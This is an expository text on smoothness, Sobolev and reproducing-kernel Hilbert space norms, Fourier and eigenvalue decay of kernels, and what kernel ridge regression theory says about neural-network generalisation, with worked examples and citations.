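# Smoothness and spectral decay in kernel and Sobolev learning theory, and what they explain about neural-network generalisation

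## Learning a function from samples: kernels, norms and wide networks

Regression means estimating an unknown function from a finite list of its values, which usually contain errors. Learning theory studies how accurate such an estimate can be and how many samples it takes. The most common assumption is that the function is smooth, meaning roughly that it does not swing up and down much over short distances. Kernel methods fit a function by solving a linear system. They measure the function's roughness by a single number and keep that number small, and theorists can predict their errors closely. The standard training rule for neural networks contains no such number, yet trained networks often predict well on inputs outside their training data, and very wide ones can behave almost exactly like kernel methods.

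### Regression and the need for an assumption

The data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each input xᵢ is a point with d coordinates, say the size and age of a house, and each output yᵢ is a number, say its price. The pairs are independent draws from one probability distribution, and every output follows the rule

y = f⋆(x) + ε,

where f⋆ is the target function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², the noise level. A learning method takes the n pairs and returns a function f. The usual score for f is its mean squared error on a fresh pair, which splits into two parts:

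E[(y − f(x))²] = σ² + E[(f(x) − f⋆(x))²].

No method can reduce σ², so f⋆ is the best possible predictor. The remaining term is the excess risk, which is the mean squared distance between f and f⋆ over new inputs. The training error instead averages (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² over the n training pairs, so a function can fit every training pair exactly and still have a large excess risk.

Without some restriction on f⋆, nothing guarantees a small excess risk. Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, proves this for binary labels, and the argument carries over to squared error. Suppose there are k equally likely inputs, a separate fair coin toss sets f⋆ to +1 or −1 at each one, and there is no noise. At an input outside the sample, f⋆ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so any prediction z has an average squared error of ½(z − 1)² + ½(z + 1)² = z² + 1 ≥ 1. A new input falls outside a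 sample of size n with probability (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, so the excess risk of any method, averaged over the coin tosses, is at least (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. For each method, at least one target must therefore give an excess risk at least this large.

With k = 1,000 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.905, while predicting zero everywhere, without any data, gives an error of exactly 1. As k grows with n fixed, the bound approaches 1 and even that small advantage disappears. Results of this type are called "no free lunch" theorems. Bach also quotes a stronger one for classification. For any method and any sequence of error levels that starts at 1/16 or lower and decreases to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's excess error is at least the nth level for every sample size n.

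The coin-toss target is hard to learn because its value at one input carries no information about its value at the next. A smooth target has similar values at nearby inputs, so each sample carries information about the points around it. Smoothness is a natural assumption for regression with squared error, but less so for classification, where the difficulty depends more on how cleanly the classes separate, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) points out.

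### A norm as a price on complicated functions

A norm gives every function a size, and a well-chosen norm gives complicated functions a large one. For functions on the interval from 0 to 1, a simple choice is

‖f‖² = f(0)² + ∫₀¹ f′(x)² dx.

The straight line f(x) = x has ‖f‖² = 1. For the wave sin(2πx), ‖f‖² is 2π², or about 20, while for sin(20πx), which has the same height but oscillates ten times as fast, it is about 1,974. A triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.01 has ‖f‖² = 400. If the 1,000 inputs are equally spaced along the interval and straight lines join their coin-toss targets, each flip between +1 and −1 adds about 4,000 to ‖f‖². About half the gaps contain a flip, so the total is roughly two million.

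A bound on the price also limits how far a function can move between neighbouring points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √|x − y|,

so a sample at x is informative about everything near x, and more so the smaller the norm. Sobolev norms, which add up the squared sizes of derivatives to some chosen order, extend the same idea to more dimensions and other degrees of smoothness.

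### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel is a symmetric function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. It must be positive definite, meaning that the double sum ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is nonnegative for all points x₁, …, xₙ and all coefficients c₁, …, cₙ. This holds exactly when K is an inner product between features of the two inputs, possibly infinitely many. A common example is the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/h), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls off over a distance set by the bandwidth h.

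Each kernel comes with its own space of functions and its own norm. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, build the space in two steps. They start from finite sums f = ∑ᵢ aᵢK(·, xᵢ), where K(·, xᵢ) is the kernel with its second argument held at xᵢ, and set

‖f‖² = ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Then they add the limits of all sequences of such sums that converge in this norm. The result is the reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, of K. Its name comes from the reproducing property: for every f in the space and every input x,

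f(x) = ⟨f, K(·, x)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product of the space. Taking an inner product with K(·, x) thus reads off the value of f at x. It follows that |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √K(x, x), so two functions that are close in the norm are close at every single point. Plenty of norms lack this feature. If the size of a function is just the integral of its square, a very thin spike is close to zero in size while its peak is as high as one likes.

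The price from the previous section turns out to be an RKHS norm. Sloan and Kaarnioja (2023), in *Doubling the rate*, give its kernel:

K(x, y) = 1 + min(x, y).

The function K(·, y) equals 1 at 0, rises with slope 1 up to y, and is constant after that. Its inner product with f is therefore f(0) · 1 + ∫₀ʸ f′(x) dx, which equals f(y) by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Kernels correspond one-to-one with function spaces and their norms (the Moore–Aronszajn theorem), so choosing a kernel means choosing a norm. Different norms can be defined on the same set of functions. For positive constants a and b, *Piecewise linear interpolation via kernels* (Karvonen, Santin and Wenzel, 2026) shows that the squared norm a·f(0)² + b·∫f′² has the kernel 1/a + min(x, y)/b. The set of functions with finite norm is the same for all a and b, and any two of these norms are equivalent, meaning that each bounds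 the other up to a constant. Many theorems require only equivalence, but the constants can be enormous, and they matter a great deal when data are limited. *A weighted kernel method for approximation that adapts to learned multivariable structure* (Darges and Weidensager, 2026) studies a family of kernels with one adjustable factor per input coordinate. Every setting of the factors strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same set of functions, but the norm of a given target varies widely with how well the factors match the coordinates it depends on.

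### Kernel ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolant

Kernel ridge regression looks for a function that fits the data and is also cheap. Over all f in the RKHS, it minimises

(1/n) ∑ᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ρ‖f‖²,

where the ridge parameter ρ ≥ 0 sets the exchange rate between fit and price. The RKHS usually has infinitely many dimensions, but the search needs only n of them. Split any candidate f into a combination of K(·, x₁), …, K(·, xₙ) and a remainder orthogonal to all of these. By the reproducing property the remainder is zero at every training input. It does nothing for the fit and adds to the price, so the best f has no remainder. What is left is a linear system with the solution

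f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (G + nρI)⁻¹ y.

Here G is the n × n matrix with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ), k(x) is the vector with entries K(x, xᵢ), y is the vector of outputs and I is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose the kernel is 1 + min(x, y) and the two noiseless samples are f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. With ρ = 0, the formula returns the line f(x) = x, which passes through both points and has squared norm 1. With ρ = ½, it returns f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x, a flatter line that misses both points and has squared norm 0.2.

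As ρ shrinks to zero, kernel ridge regression approaches its ridgeless limit, f(x) = k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y, provided G is invertible. This function is called the minimum-norm interpolant because it passes through every training pair and has the smallest norm of any function in the RKHS that does so. If h is any other interpolant in the RKHS, then h − f vanishes at every training input and is therefore orthogonal to f, so Pythagoras gives ‖h‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖h − f‖². For the kernel 1 + min(x, y), with samples at both ends of the interval, the minimum-norm interpolant joins neighbouring points with straight lines, by a theorem of Karvonen, Santin and Wenzel.

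The same identity gives the guarantee that the coin-toss example ruled out. Suppose there is no noise and f⋆ has a finite norm. Then f⋆ is itself an interpolant, so the error f⋆ − f has a norm no larger than ‖f⋆‖, and it vanishes at the samples. The cheapest function that vanishes at two neighbouring samples a distance Δ apart and reaches height h midway between them is a triangular tent, and its price is 4h²/Δ. The error in the gap is therefore at most ½‖f⋆‖√Δ. Samples 0.01 apart pin the target down to within 0.05 · ‖f⋆‖ everywhere between them. Kanagawa and colleagues give the version for a general kernel:

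|f⋆(x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f⋆‖ · √(K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀG⁻¹k(x)).

The square root depends only on the kernel and the positions of the inputs. The target enters only through ‖f⋆‖, so the choice of norm matters a great deal.

With noisy outputs the minimum-norm interpolant reproduces the noise along with the signal, and a positive ρ lets the fitted function miss the noisy points. Stopping early has a similar effect. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, write down what happens when gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, minimises the training error in the RKHS from the starting function zero. After time t the fitted function is

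f_t(x) = k(x)ᵀ (I − e^(−2tG/n)) G⁻¹ y.

At t = 0 this is zero, and as t grows it tends to the minimum-norm interpolant. The objective has no norm term, so the bias toward a small norm comes from the starting point and the path of the descent.

### Neural networks and two kinds of training

A fully connected neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the previous layer, adds an offset and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps t to max(0, t). The last layer returns a weighted sum. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width. Training by gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly moves them a small step against the gradient of the training error. Because the output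 depends nonlinearly on the inner weights, there is no general closed formula for the parameters that training reaches.

On the line, a ReLU network with one hidden layer has the form f(x) = ∑ⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ). Each neuron contributes a function with a single kink, at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ. The kernel 1 + min(x, y) is a close relative, since for inputs between 0 and 1

min(x, y) = x − max(0, x − y).

A kernel ridge solution with this kernel is therefore a small ReLU network whose kinks are fixed at the training inputs, with only the outer weights free. Gradient descent on a full network can also move the kinks.

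Two kinds of training differ in how far the kinks move. In the kernel regime, each parameter changes so little that the network's features, here the kinks, stay close to their random starting positions. The network then behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which is built from the gradients of the output with respect to the parameters. In feature learning, the features change to suit the task, and the kinks can move to where the target bends. Width alone does not determine which kind of training occurs. Haas and colleagues note that, with minor modifications, gradient flow on an infinitely wide network gives exactly the f_t above with the neural tangent kernel in place of K, but that other ways of scaling the parameters with width preserve feature learning even at infinite width.

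Distinguishing the two kinds of training lets us ask precisely how much of a network's accuracy on new inputs follows from the smoothness of the target, as measured by a kernel norm. In the kernel regime, the theory of kernel ridge regression should give the answer once the norm associated with the neural tangent kernel is known. With feature learning there is no fixed kernel, and so no fixed norm, and separate proofs and experiments are needed to find where the kernel predictions still hold.

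## How Fourier decay defines a smoothness norm

The norm whose square is f(0)² + ∫f′² restricts the first derivative of f but no higher ones. Sobolev norms can restrict derivatives of any order, and the most convenient way to define them is to write the function as a sum of waves. Differentiation multiplies each wave by a factor proportional to its frequency, so a function has many square-integrable derivatives when its high-frequency waves have small enough amplitudes.

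### Derivatives of a periodic function

Let f be a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that repeats with period 1, so that f(0) = f(1). Its Fourier series is

f(x) = ∑ₖ cₖ e^(2πikx), where cₖ = ∫₀¹ f(x) e^(−2πikx) dx

and k runs over all integers. When f is real, the terms for k and −k add up to a single wave with |k| cycles in the interval. The size |cₖ| is half the amplitude of this wave. The angle of the complex number cₖ is its phase, which determines where the peaks lie.

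Differentiating e^(2πikx) multiplies it by 2πik. The derivative f′ therefore has the coefficients 2πik·cₖ, and the s-th derivative has the coefficients (2πik)^s cₖ. Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras' theorem for infinitely many orthogonal waves, equates ∫|f|² with ∑ₖ|cₖ|². For the s-th derivative it gives

∫₀¹ |f⁽ˢ⁾(x)|² dx = ∑ₖ (2πk)^(2s) |cₖ|².

The Sobolev norm of order s uses nearly the same weights:

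‖f‖ₛ² = ∑ₖ (1 + k²)^s |cₖ|².

The added 1 gives the constant term c₀ a nonzero weight. With s = 1 the sum equals ∫f² + (1/4π²)∫f′². For larger whole numbers s, expanding the bracket gives the integrals of f² and of the squares of its first s derivatives, each multiplied by a positive constant. The norm is finite exactly when all of these integrals are, and the Sobolev space H^s consists of the functions with finite norm. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) starts from weighted coefficient sums in a general basis, and choosing the Fourier basis gives the usual Sobolev smoothness of periodic functions.

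Nothing in the sum requires s to be a whole number. At s = ½ the weight is roughly |k|, which lies between the weight 1 of the plain integral ∫f² and the weight k² of the first derivative. Fractional orders also have a meaning without Fourier series. Shift f by a distance t and compare it with the original:

∫₀¹ |f(x + t) − f(x)|² dx = ∑ₖ 4 sin²(πkt) |cₖ|².

If we divide both sides by t^(1+2s), with s between 0 and 1, and integrate over all t > 0, the substitution u = |k|t turns the k-th term into |k|^(2s)|cₖ|² times a constant independent of k. A fractional norm thus measures how quickly the average squared change over a distance t shrinks as t shrinks. For orders above 1, the same comparison applies to the highest whole-order derivative. *Escaping the native space of Sobolev kernels by interpolation* (2025) splits the order into a whole number of derivatives and a remainder between 0 and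 1.

### A jump and a kink

The square wave equals 1 on the first half of the interval and −1 on the second half. Its coefficients are zero for even k, and for odd k they have size

|cₖ| = 2/(π|k|).

The terms of ‖f‖ₛ² therefore behave like k^(2s−2). Their sum converges only when 2s − 2 < −1, so the square wave lies in H^s exactly when s < ½. At s = ½ the sum diverges slowly, with each tenfold increase in the highest frequency included adding about 0.93. At s = 1 it grows in proportion to the highest frequency.

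Integrating the square wave gives a triangle wave, which rises from 0 to ½ with slope 1 and falls back with slope −1. Integration divides each coefficient by 2πik, so for odd k

|cₖ| = 1/(π²k²).

For the triangle wave, the terms of the sum behave like k^(2s−4), so it lies in H^s exactly when s < 3/2. It belongs to H¹ although it has no ordinary derivative at its two corners, because Sobolev spaces use weak derivatives. A weak derivative only has to satisfy the integration-by-parts formula, and the value at a single point does not affect an integral. The weak derivative of the triangle wave is the square wave.

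More generally, if f is smooth except that its m-th derivative jumps at some point, its Fourier coefficients shrink like 1/k^(m+1), and f lies in H^s for s < m + ½.

A function on an interval need not be periodic, and repeating it periodically can introduce jumps. The straight line f(x) = x, repeated with period 1, drops from 1 to 0 at every whole number. Its coefficients have size 1/(2π|k|), so by this measure it is no smoother than the square wave. Placing the interval inside a longer one avoids the jumps, because the function can be extended so that its ends join smoothly. *Fast Kernel Methods* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) does this for regions inside the cube [−L, L]^d, using waves of period 4L. The weighted coefficient sum of a suitable extension and the Sobolev norm on the region then bound each other, up to a constant that depends on the region.

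### Translation-invariant kernels

On the whole of d-dimensional space, the frequency becomes a vector ω with d coordinates and the sum becomes an integral:

f(x) = ∫ f̂(ω) e^(i⟨ω,x⟩) dω.

A derivative along the j-th coordinate multiplies f̂(ω) by iωⱼ, and the Sobolev norm becomes

‖f‖ₛ² = ∫ (1 + ‖ω‖²)^s |f̂(ω)|² dω.

Many common kernels are translation-invariant, which means that K(x, x′) depends only on the difference x − x′. Bochner's theorem describes all the continuous ones. A continuous function of x − x′ is a kernel exactly when

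K(x, x′) = ∫ w(ω) e^(i⟨ω,x−x′⟩) dω

for some non-negative weight w with a finite total. One direction takes a single line, because inserting the integral into the double sum that defines positive definiteness gives

∑ᵢ∑ⱼ aᵢaⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∫ w(ω) |∑ᵢ aᵢ e^(i⟨ω,xᵢ⟩)|² dω ≥ 0.

In general the weight is a measure and may concentrate on single frequencies. If K is integrable as a function of x − x′, the weight is an ordinary function, the spectral density. The requirement that the double sum never be negative rules out some plausible measures of similarity. Suppose K equals 1 for inputs less than 1 apart and 0 otherwise. The points 0, 0.9 and 1.8 with coefficients 1, −1 and 1 give a double sum of 3 − 4 = −1, so this K is not a kernel.

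When w is positive everywhere, the RKHS norm of K is

‖f‖² = ∫ |f̂(ω)|² / w(ω) dω.

The reproducing property confirms this formula. The function K(·, x) has the Fourier transform w(ω)e^(−i⟨ω,x⟩), so in its inner product with f the factor w cancels the division by w, which leaves ∫ f̂(ω)e^(i⟨ω,x⟩) dω = f(x). Because the norm divides |f̂(ω)|² by w(ω), a component of f at a frequency where w is small adds a lot to the norm. Kanagawa and colleagues conclude that |f̂|² must shrink faster than w at high frequencies for f to belong to the space. This w describes the kernel on all of space; when inputs follow a particular distribution, a sequence of eigenvalues plays the same role.

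For the Laplace kernel e^(−|x−x′|/h) in one dimension, w(ω) = (h/π)/(1 + h²ω²). Putting this into the norm and converting back from frequencies to inputs gives

‖f‖² = (1/2h) ∫f² + (h/2) ∫f′².

So the RKHS is H¹. At h = 1 the squared norm is ½(∫f² + ∫f′²). *Reproducing Kernels of Sobolev Spaces on R^d and Applications to Embedding Constants* (Novak, Ullrich and colleagues, 2017) gives ½e^(−|x−x′|) as the kernel for the squared norm ∫f² + ∫f′². The two formulas agree because halving a kernel doubles its squared norm.

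### Which kernel gives which space

Other kernels rarely give such a clean formula, but the rate at which w shrinks is enough to identify the space. Suppose there are positive constants c and C with

c(1 + ‖ω‖²)^(−s) ≤ w(ω) ≤ C(1 + ‖ω‖²)^(−s)

for all ω. Dividing |f̂(ω)|² by each part and integrating shows that the squared RKHS norm lies between ‖f‖ₛ²/C and ‖f‖ₛ²/c. The RKHS is then H^s with an equivalent norm. *Unified Native Spaces in Kernel Methods* (2025) names this link as one reason for the popularity of the Matérn kernels in statistics and machine learning.

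The Matérn kernels have an adjustable order ν > 0. Their spectral density is proportional to (2ν/h² + ‖ω‖²)^(−ν−d/2), which satisfies the condition with s = ν + d/2. The Laplace kernel is the case ν = ½. At ν = 3/2 the kernel is (1 + √3r/h)e^(−√3r/h), where r is the distance between the two inputs. As ν → ∞, the kernel approaches a Gaussian.

*Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (Lee and Javidi, 2025) works out the Fourier decay for several more kernel families. The Sobolev order is half the decay exponent.

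| Kernel | Spectral density at high frequency | RKHS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, e^(−r/h) | ‖ω‖^(−(d+1)) | H^((d+1)/2) |
| Matérn of order ν | ‖ω‖^(−(2ν+d)) | H^(ν+d/2) |
| γ-exponential, e^(−r^γ) with 0 < γ < 2 | ‖ω‖^(−(γ+d)) | H^((γ+d)/2) |
| Piecewise polynomial of order q ≥ 1 | ‖ω‖^(−(2q+1+d)) | H^(q+(d+1)/2) |
| Rational quadratic, (1 + r²)^(−a) | exponentially small | inside every H^s |
| Gaussian, e^(−r²/h²) | e^(−h²‖ω‖²/4) | inside every H^s |

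Every power law in the table depends on the input dimension d. The Laplace kernel has the same formula in every dimension, but functions in its RKHS must have one square-integrable derivative when d = 1 and five when d = 9.

The Gaussian kernel's norm weights |f̂(ω)|² by a multiple of e^(h²‖ω‖²/4), which grows faster than any power of ‖ω‖, so a function with finite Gaussian norm has finite Sobolev norms of all orders. At h = 1 in one dimension, the weight at ω = 10 is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times the weight at ω = 0, whereas the ratio for the Laplace kernel is 101. A function can have infinitely many derivatives and still lie in no Gaussian RKHS. For example, 1/(1 + x²) lies in every Sobolev space, but its Fourier transform is ½e^(−|ω|), and e^(−2|ω|) decays too slowly to offset e^(h²ω²/4) for any bandwidth h. The St-Flour notes describe how statisticians model rougher functions with a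 Gaussian kernel by shrinking the bandwidth as the sample grows.

Many smoothness classes lie between power-law and Gaussian Fourier decay. In *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions*, Ming and Yu (2026) order such classes by decay rate, from Sobolev functions through stretched-exponential and faster-than-exponential decay to bandlimited functions, which have no frequencies above some limit. They approximate functions in each class by sums of waves with random frequencies. The error falls as a power of the number of waves in the Sobolev class, up to a logarithmic factor, and faster than any power in the other classes.

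Choosing how fast a kernel's spectral density decays also gives control over the smoothness of randomly generated functions. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) pretrain a neural network that makes predictions for tables of data, using only synthetic tables. Some of the synthetic functions are random draws from a Gaussian process, whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian with the kernel as their covariance. To vary the smoothness of these functions, they pick the kernel's spectral density at random, with power-law tails of different steepness. They prove that if the density shrinks like ‖ω‖^(−q) with q > 2d, a random draw lies in H^s with probability one when s < (q − d)/2 and with probability zero otherwise. The RKHS of the same kernel is H^(q/2) if the density also satisfies the two-sided bound at low frequencies. A random draw is therefore d/2 orders rougher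 than the functions in the RKHS.

### Why the order must exceed d/2

Every RKHS in the table has an order above d/2, and this is no accident. In an RKHS the value f(x) must depend continuously on f. In H^s, the Fourier formula and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give

|f(x)| ≤ ∫ |f̂(ω)| dω ≤ ‖f‖ₛ · (∫ (1 + ‖ω‖²)^(−s) dω)^(1/2).

The shell of frequencies with length between r and r + dr has volume proportional to r^(d−1) dr, so for large r the last integral behaves like ∫ r^(d−1−2s) dr, which converges exactly when 2s > d.

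When s ≤ d/2 the integral diverges, and functions in the space need not be continuous. Let I be the integral of (1 + ‖ω‖²)^(−s) over ‖ω‖ < R, and let f̂(ω) = (1 + ‖ω‖²)^(−s)/I for those frequencies and zero elsewhere. Then f(0) = 1 and ‖f‖ₛ² = 1/I. As R grows, I grows without limit, so the norm of f shrinks to zero while f(0) remains 1. A function can therefore fit the sample f(0) = 1 with an arbitrarily small norm, and the sample gives no information about the values at neighbouring points.

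The condition also determines whether the elements of H^s have well-defined values at individual points. *Asymptotic Bounds for Smoothness Parameter Estimates in Gaussian Process Interpolation* (2022) notes that for s > d/2 each element corresponds to exactly one continuous function. For smaller s, an element is a class of functions that may differ at single points. In one dimension, where d/2 = ½, the discontinuous square wave is in H^s only for s < ½.

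For a target with three inputs, s = 2 is enough. With 100 inputs, s must exceed 50, and with the 3,072 inputs of a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, it must exceed 1,536. The theory allows such a strong assumption, but it is hard to defend for a real target.

### Sizes without phases

A Sobolev norm depends only on the sizes |cₖ| of the Fourier coefficients, not on their phases. Shifting a periodic function changes only the phases, so it is reasonable that the norm doesn't change. But the phases also determine how the waves combine. In the square wave, they make the waves sum to a constant on each half of the interval, so all the change happens in two jumps.

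Replacing the phases of the square wave's Fourier coefficients with random ones, while keeping their sizes, leaves the norm in every H^s unchanged. The phases at k and −k must be opposite so that the function stays real. With probability one, the new function is continuous and wiggles irregularly at all scales over the whole interval. Brownian motion, the random path of a diffusing particle, has coefficients of the same typical size. Kanagawa and colleagues expand it in sine waves √2 sin((i − ½)πx) with independent Gaussian coefficients, the i-th having standard deviation 1/((i − ½)π). Such a path is rough at every point, while the square wave is constant except for jumps at two points, yet both lie in H^s only for s < ½.

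The norm whose square is f(0)² + ∫f′², which is defined without Fourier series, also does not depend on where a function is steep. Suppose two functions on [0, 1] both start at 0. The first is flat except for one ramp with slope 100 over a length of 0.01, and the second zigzags with slope ±10 over the whole interval. Both have a squared norm of 100. A kernel method with the same bandwidth everywhere needs a large norm to represent a function that is smooth in most places and steep in one. Function spaces built from single neurons, whose kinks can sit anywhere, give an isolated kink a much smaller norm.

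### What norm equivalence leaves open

Equivalent norms define the same set of functions. Doumèche and colleagues point out that they also give the same rate of convergence, meaning that the error falls as the same power of the sample size n. However, the constants by which the two norms bound each other can still depend strongly on the bandwidth and the dimension.

Take the Laplace kernel with bandwidth 1 and again with bandwidth h < 1. Comparing their spectral densities at frequency ω shows that the second squared norm weights |f̂(ω)|² more heavily than the first by the factor

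h^(−d) · ((1 + h²‖ω‖²)/(1 + ‖ω‖²))^((d+1)/2).

This factor falls from h^(−d) at frequency zero to h at very high frequencies. With h = 0.1 and one input, the two squared norms differ by at most a factor of 10. With ten inputs, both kernels have the RKHS H^(11/2), but the second squared norm can be anywhere from a tenth of the first to ten billion times as large, with the largest ratios for slowly varying functions. *Interpolation and Learning with Scale Dependent Kernels* (2020) makes the general point for Matérn kernels that every bandwidth gives the same Sobolev space, but the constants relating the norms depend on the bandwidth.

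Textbook definitions of the Sobolev norm differ in high dimension. Novak and colleagues add up the squared L² norms of all partial derivatives up to order s, counting each one once. In Fourier terms, their weight is the sum of all products of the ωⱼ² with total degree at most s. The other common definition uses the weight (1 + ‖ω‖²)^s, which expands into the same products but with multinomial coefficients. For high-frequency waves along a single coordinate axis, the two weights are almost equal. For high-frequency waves along the diagonal, where all coordinates of ω are equal, the second weight is larger by a factor of about d^s divided by the number of products of degree s. This factor is about 200 for ten inputs and s = 6, and about 3.7 million for 20 inputs and s = 11, the smallest whole order above d/2. A function that mixes all 20 inputs can thus have a small H¹¹ norm under one definition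 and a very large one under the other.

What counts as a "small" norm also depends on the dimension d. Novak and colleagues prove that the largest value a function with norm 1 can reach shrinks exponentially as d grows. If the norm includes derivatives of every order, this value is (2/(3π))^(d/2). Under this norm, a function of 10 inputs that reaches the value 1 anywhere must have a norm of at least 2,300, and a function of 20 inputs at least 5.4 million. An assumption such as ‖f⋆‖ ≤ 1 therefore becomes much more restrictive as inputs are added.

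Even for functions of a single input, membership in a Sobolev space doesn't determine how large the norm is. Doumèche and colleagues consider the power x^m on the interval from −1 to 1, which has derivatives of every order. Its squared norm of order 1, ∫f² + ∫f′², is 2/(2m + 1) + 2m²/(2m − 1), and its squared norm of order m is at least 2(m!)². For x¹⁰, the first is about 10.6 and the second is at least 26 trillion. A higher order s gives an error bound that falls faster with the sample size, but the bound also contains the squared norm of order s as a factor, so a lower order can give the better guarantee when the sample is limited.

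## Kernel eigenvalues, capacity and source conditions

A kernel's spectral density describes the kernel over the whole space, but the excess risk averages the error over the input distribution P. Error bounds for kernel methods therefore use a decomposition that depends on both the kernel and P. In this decomposition, the target is a sum of functions that are orthogonal under P, each with its own eigenvalue. A component of a given size adds more to the RKHS norm when its eigenvalue is smaller.

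### The integral operator and Mercer's expansion

The integral operator T turns a function f into a kernel-weighted average over the inputs:

(Tf)(x) = E[K(x, X) f(X)],

where X is a random input from P. An eigenfunction of T is a function e that T merely multiplies by a number μ, its eigenvalue, so that Te = μe. For a bounded kernel, T has eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … > 0. The eigenfunctions are orthonormal under P, which means that E[eᵢ(X)eⱼ(X)] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Mercer's theorem, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) review in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, rebuilds a continuous kernel on a compact set from these pieces:

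K(x, x′) = ∑ⱼ μⱼ eⱼ(x) eⱼ(x′).

Setting x′ = x and averaging over P gives ∑ⱼ μⱼ = E[K(X, X)]. The Laplace, Matérn and Gaussian kernels all have K(x, x) = 1, so their eigenvalues sum to 1 under every input distribution.

Now write a function as f = ∑ⱼ cⱼeⱼ, with coefficients cⱼ = E[f(X)eⱼ(X)]. Its mean square and its squared RKHS norm are

E[f(X)²] = ∑ⱼ cⱼ² and ‖f‖² = ∑ⱼ cⱼ²/μⱼ.

The norm formula follows from the reproducing property by the same cancellation as before, with μⱼ in place of the spectral density w(ω).

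For the kernel min(x, y) and inputs uniform on [0, 1], differentiating Te = μe twice gives −e = μe″, with e(0) = 0 and e′(1) = 0. The solutions are √2 sin((j − ½)πx), with eigenvalues 1/((j − ½)²π²). The first three eigenvalues are about 0.405, 0.045 and 0.016, and the full sequence sums to ½, the average of min(x, x) = x. The eigenvalues are also the variances of the random coefficients when Brownian motion is expanded in these sine functions.

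Both the eigenvalues and the eigenfunctions change with P. For example, if the two coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 0.1, the linear kernel x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ on the plane has eigenfunctions x₁ and 10x₂, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. If the standard deviations are swapped, the eigenfunctions become 10x₁ and x₂, with eigenvalues 0.01 and 1. The function f(x) = x₂ has RKHS norm 1 in both cases, because the norm does not depend on P.

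### Counting Fourier modes

The eigenvalues are easiest to find on the torus, the cube [0, 1]^d with opposite faces joined. A translation-invariant kernel on the torus has the form

K(x, x′) = ∑ₖ wₖ e^(2πi⟨k,x−x′⟩),

where k runs over all vectors of d whole numbers. If the inputs are uniform, applying T to the wave e^(2πi⟨k,x⟩) multiplies it by wₖ. The eigenfunctions are therefore the Fourier modes and the eigenvalues are the weights wₖ. For the Sobolev space H^s, the weights are wₖ = (1 + ‖k‖²)^(−s).

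To find μⱼ, we sort the modes by frequency and count them. Each k sits in its own cube of volume 1, so the number of modes with ‖k‖ ≤ R is close to the volume of a ball of radius R, which is V_d·R^d for a constant V_d. With d = 2 and R = 10, the volume is about 314 and the exact count is 317. An eigenvalue at frequency R is about R^(−2s), and its rank j is about V_d·R^d. Solving for R gives

μⱼ ≈ (j/V_d)^(−2s/d).

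The capacity exponent α is defined by μⱼ ~ j^(−α), meaning that μⱼ lies between two positive constant multiples of j^(−α). For H^s on the d-dimensional torus, α = 2s/d. The eigenvalues have a finite sum exactly when α > 1, or equivalently s > d/2, which is the condition for H^s to be an RKHS.

The number of modes up to a given frequency grows quickly with the number of inputs, d. Five modes have frequency at most 2 when d = 1, 13 when d = 2 and 4,541 when d = 10. With ten inputs and s = 6, the capacity exponent is 1.2, but the eigenvalues initially fall in steps. The constant function has eigenvalue 1, followed by 20 eigenvalues of 1/64, 180 of 1/729 and 960 of 1/4,096. The power law fits the eigenvalues well only at much higher ranks, which may exceed the sample size.

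### Which input distributions change the exponent

For distributions other than the uniform one, an exact formula for the eigenvalues is rare, but a variational formula allows comparisons:

μⱼ = max over V of min over f in V of E[f(X)²]/‖f‖²,

where V ranges over the j-dimensional subspaces of the RKHS. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) notes that distributions with the same support give different eigenvalues and eigenfunctions but the same RKHS, so P affects only the numerator. Suppose the inputs lie in a bounded region and their density never exceeds κ. Then E[f(X)²] ≤ κ∫f², and every eigenvalue is at most κ times its counterpart for the plain integral. *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to remove the unknown distribution from its estimates.

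If the density stays above some c > 0 on a single ball, taking V among the functions that vanish outside this ball gives a matching lower bound. If the RKHS is H^m, both bounds fall like j^(−2m/d), so α = 2m/d even if the density is zero elsewhere. *Infinite-Dimensional Spherical Kernel ridge Regression* (Matteo, Stöcker and Tavakoli, 2026) gives the rate j^(−(1+2ν/d)) for the Matérn kernel of order ν with bounded density and support, which is the same exponent because m = ν + d/2. It also gives a stretched exponential, e^(−c·j^(1/d)) for some constant c, for the Gaussian kernel.

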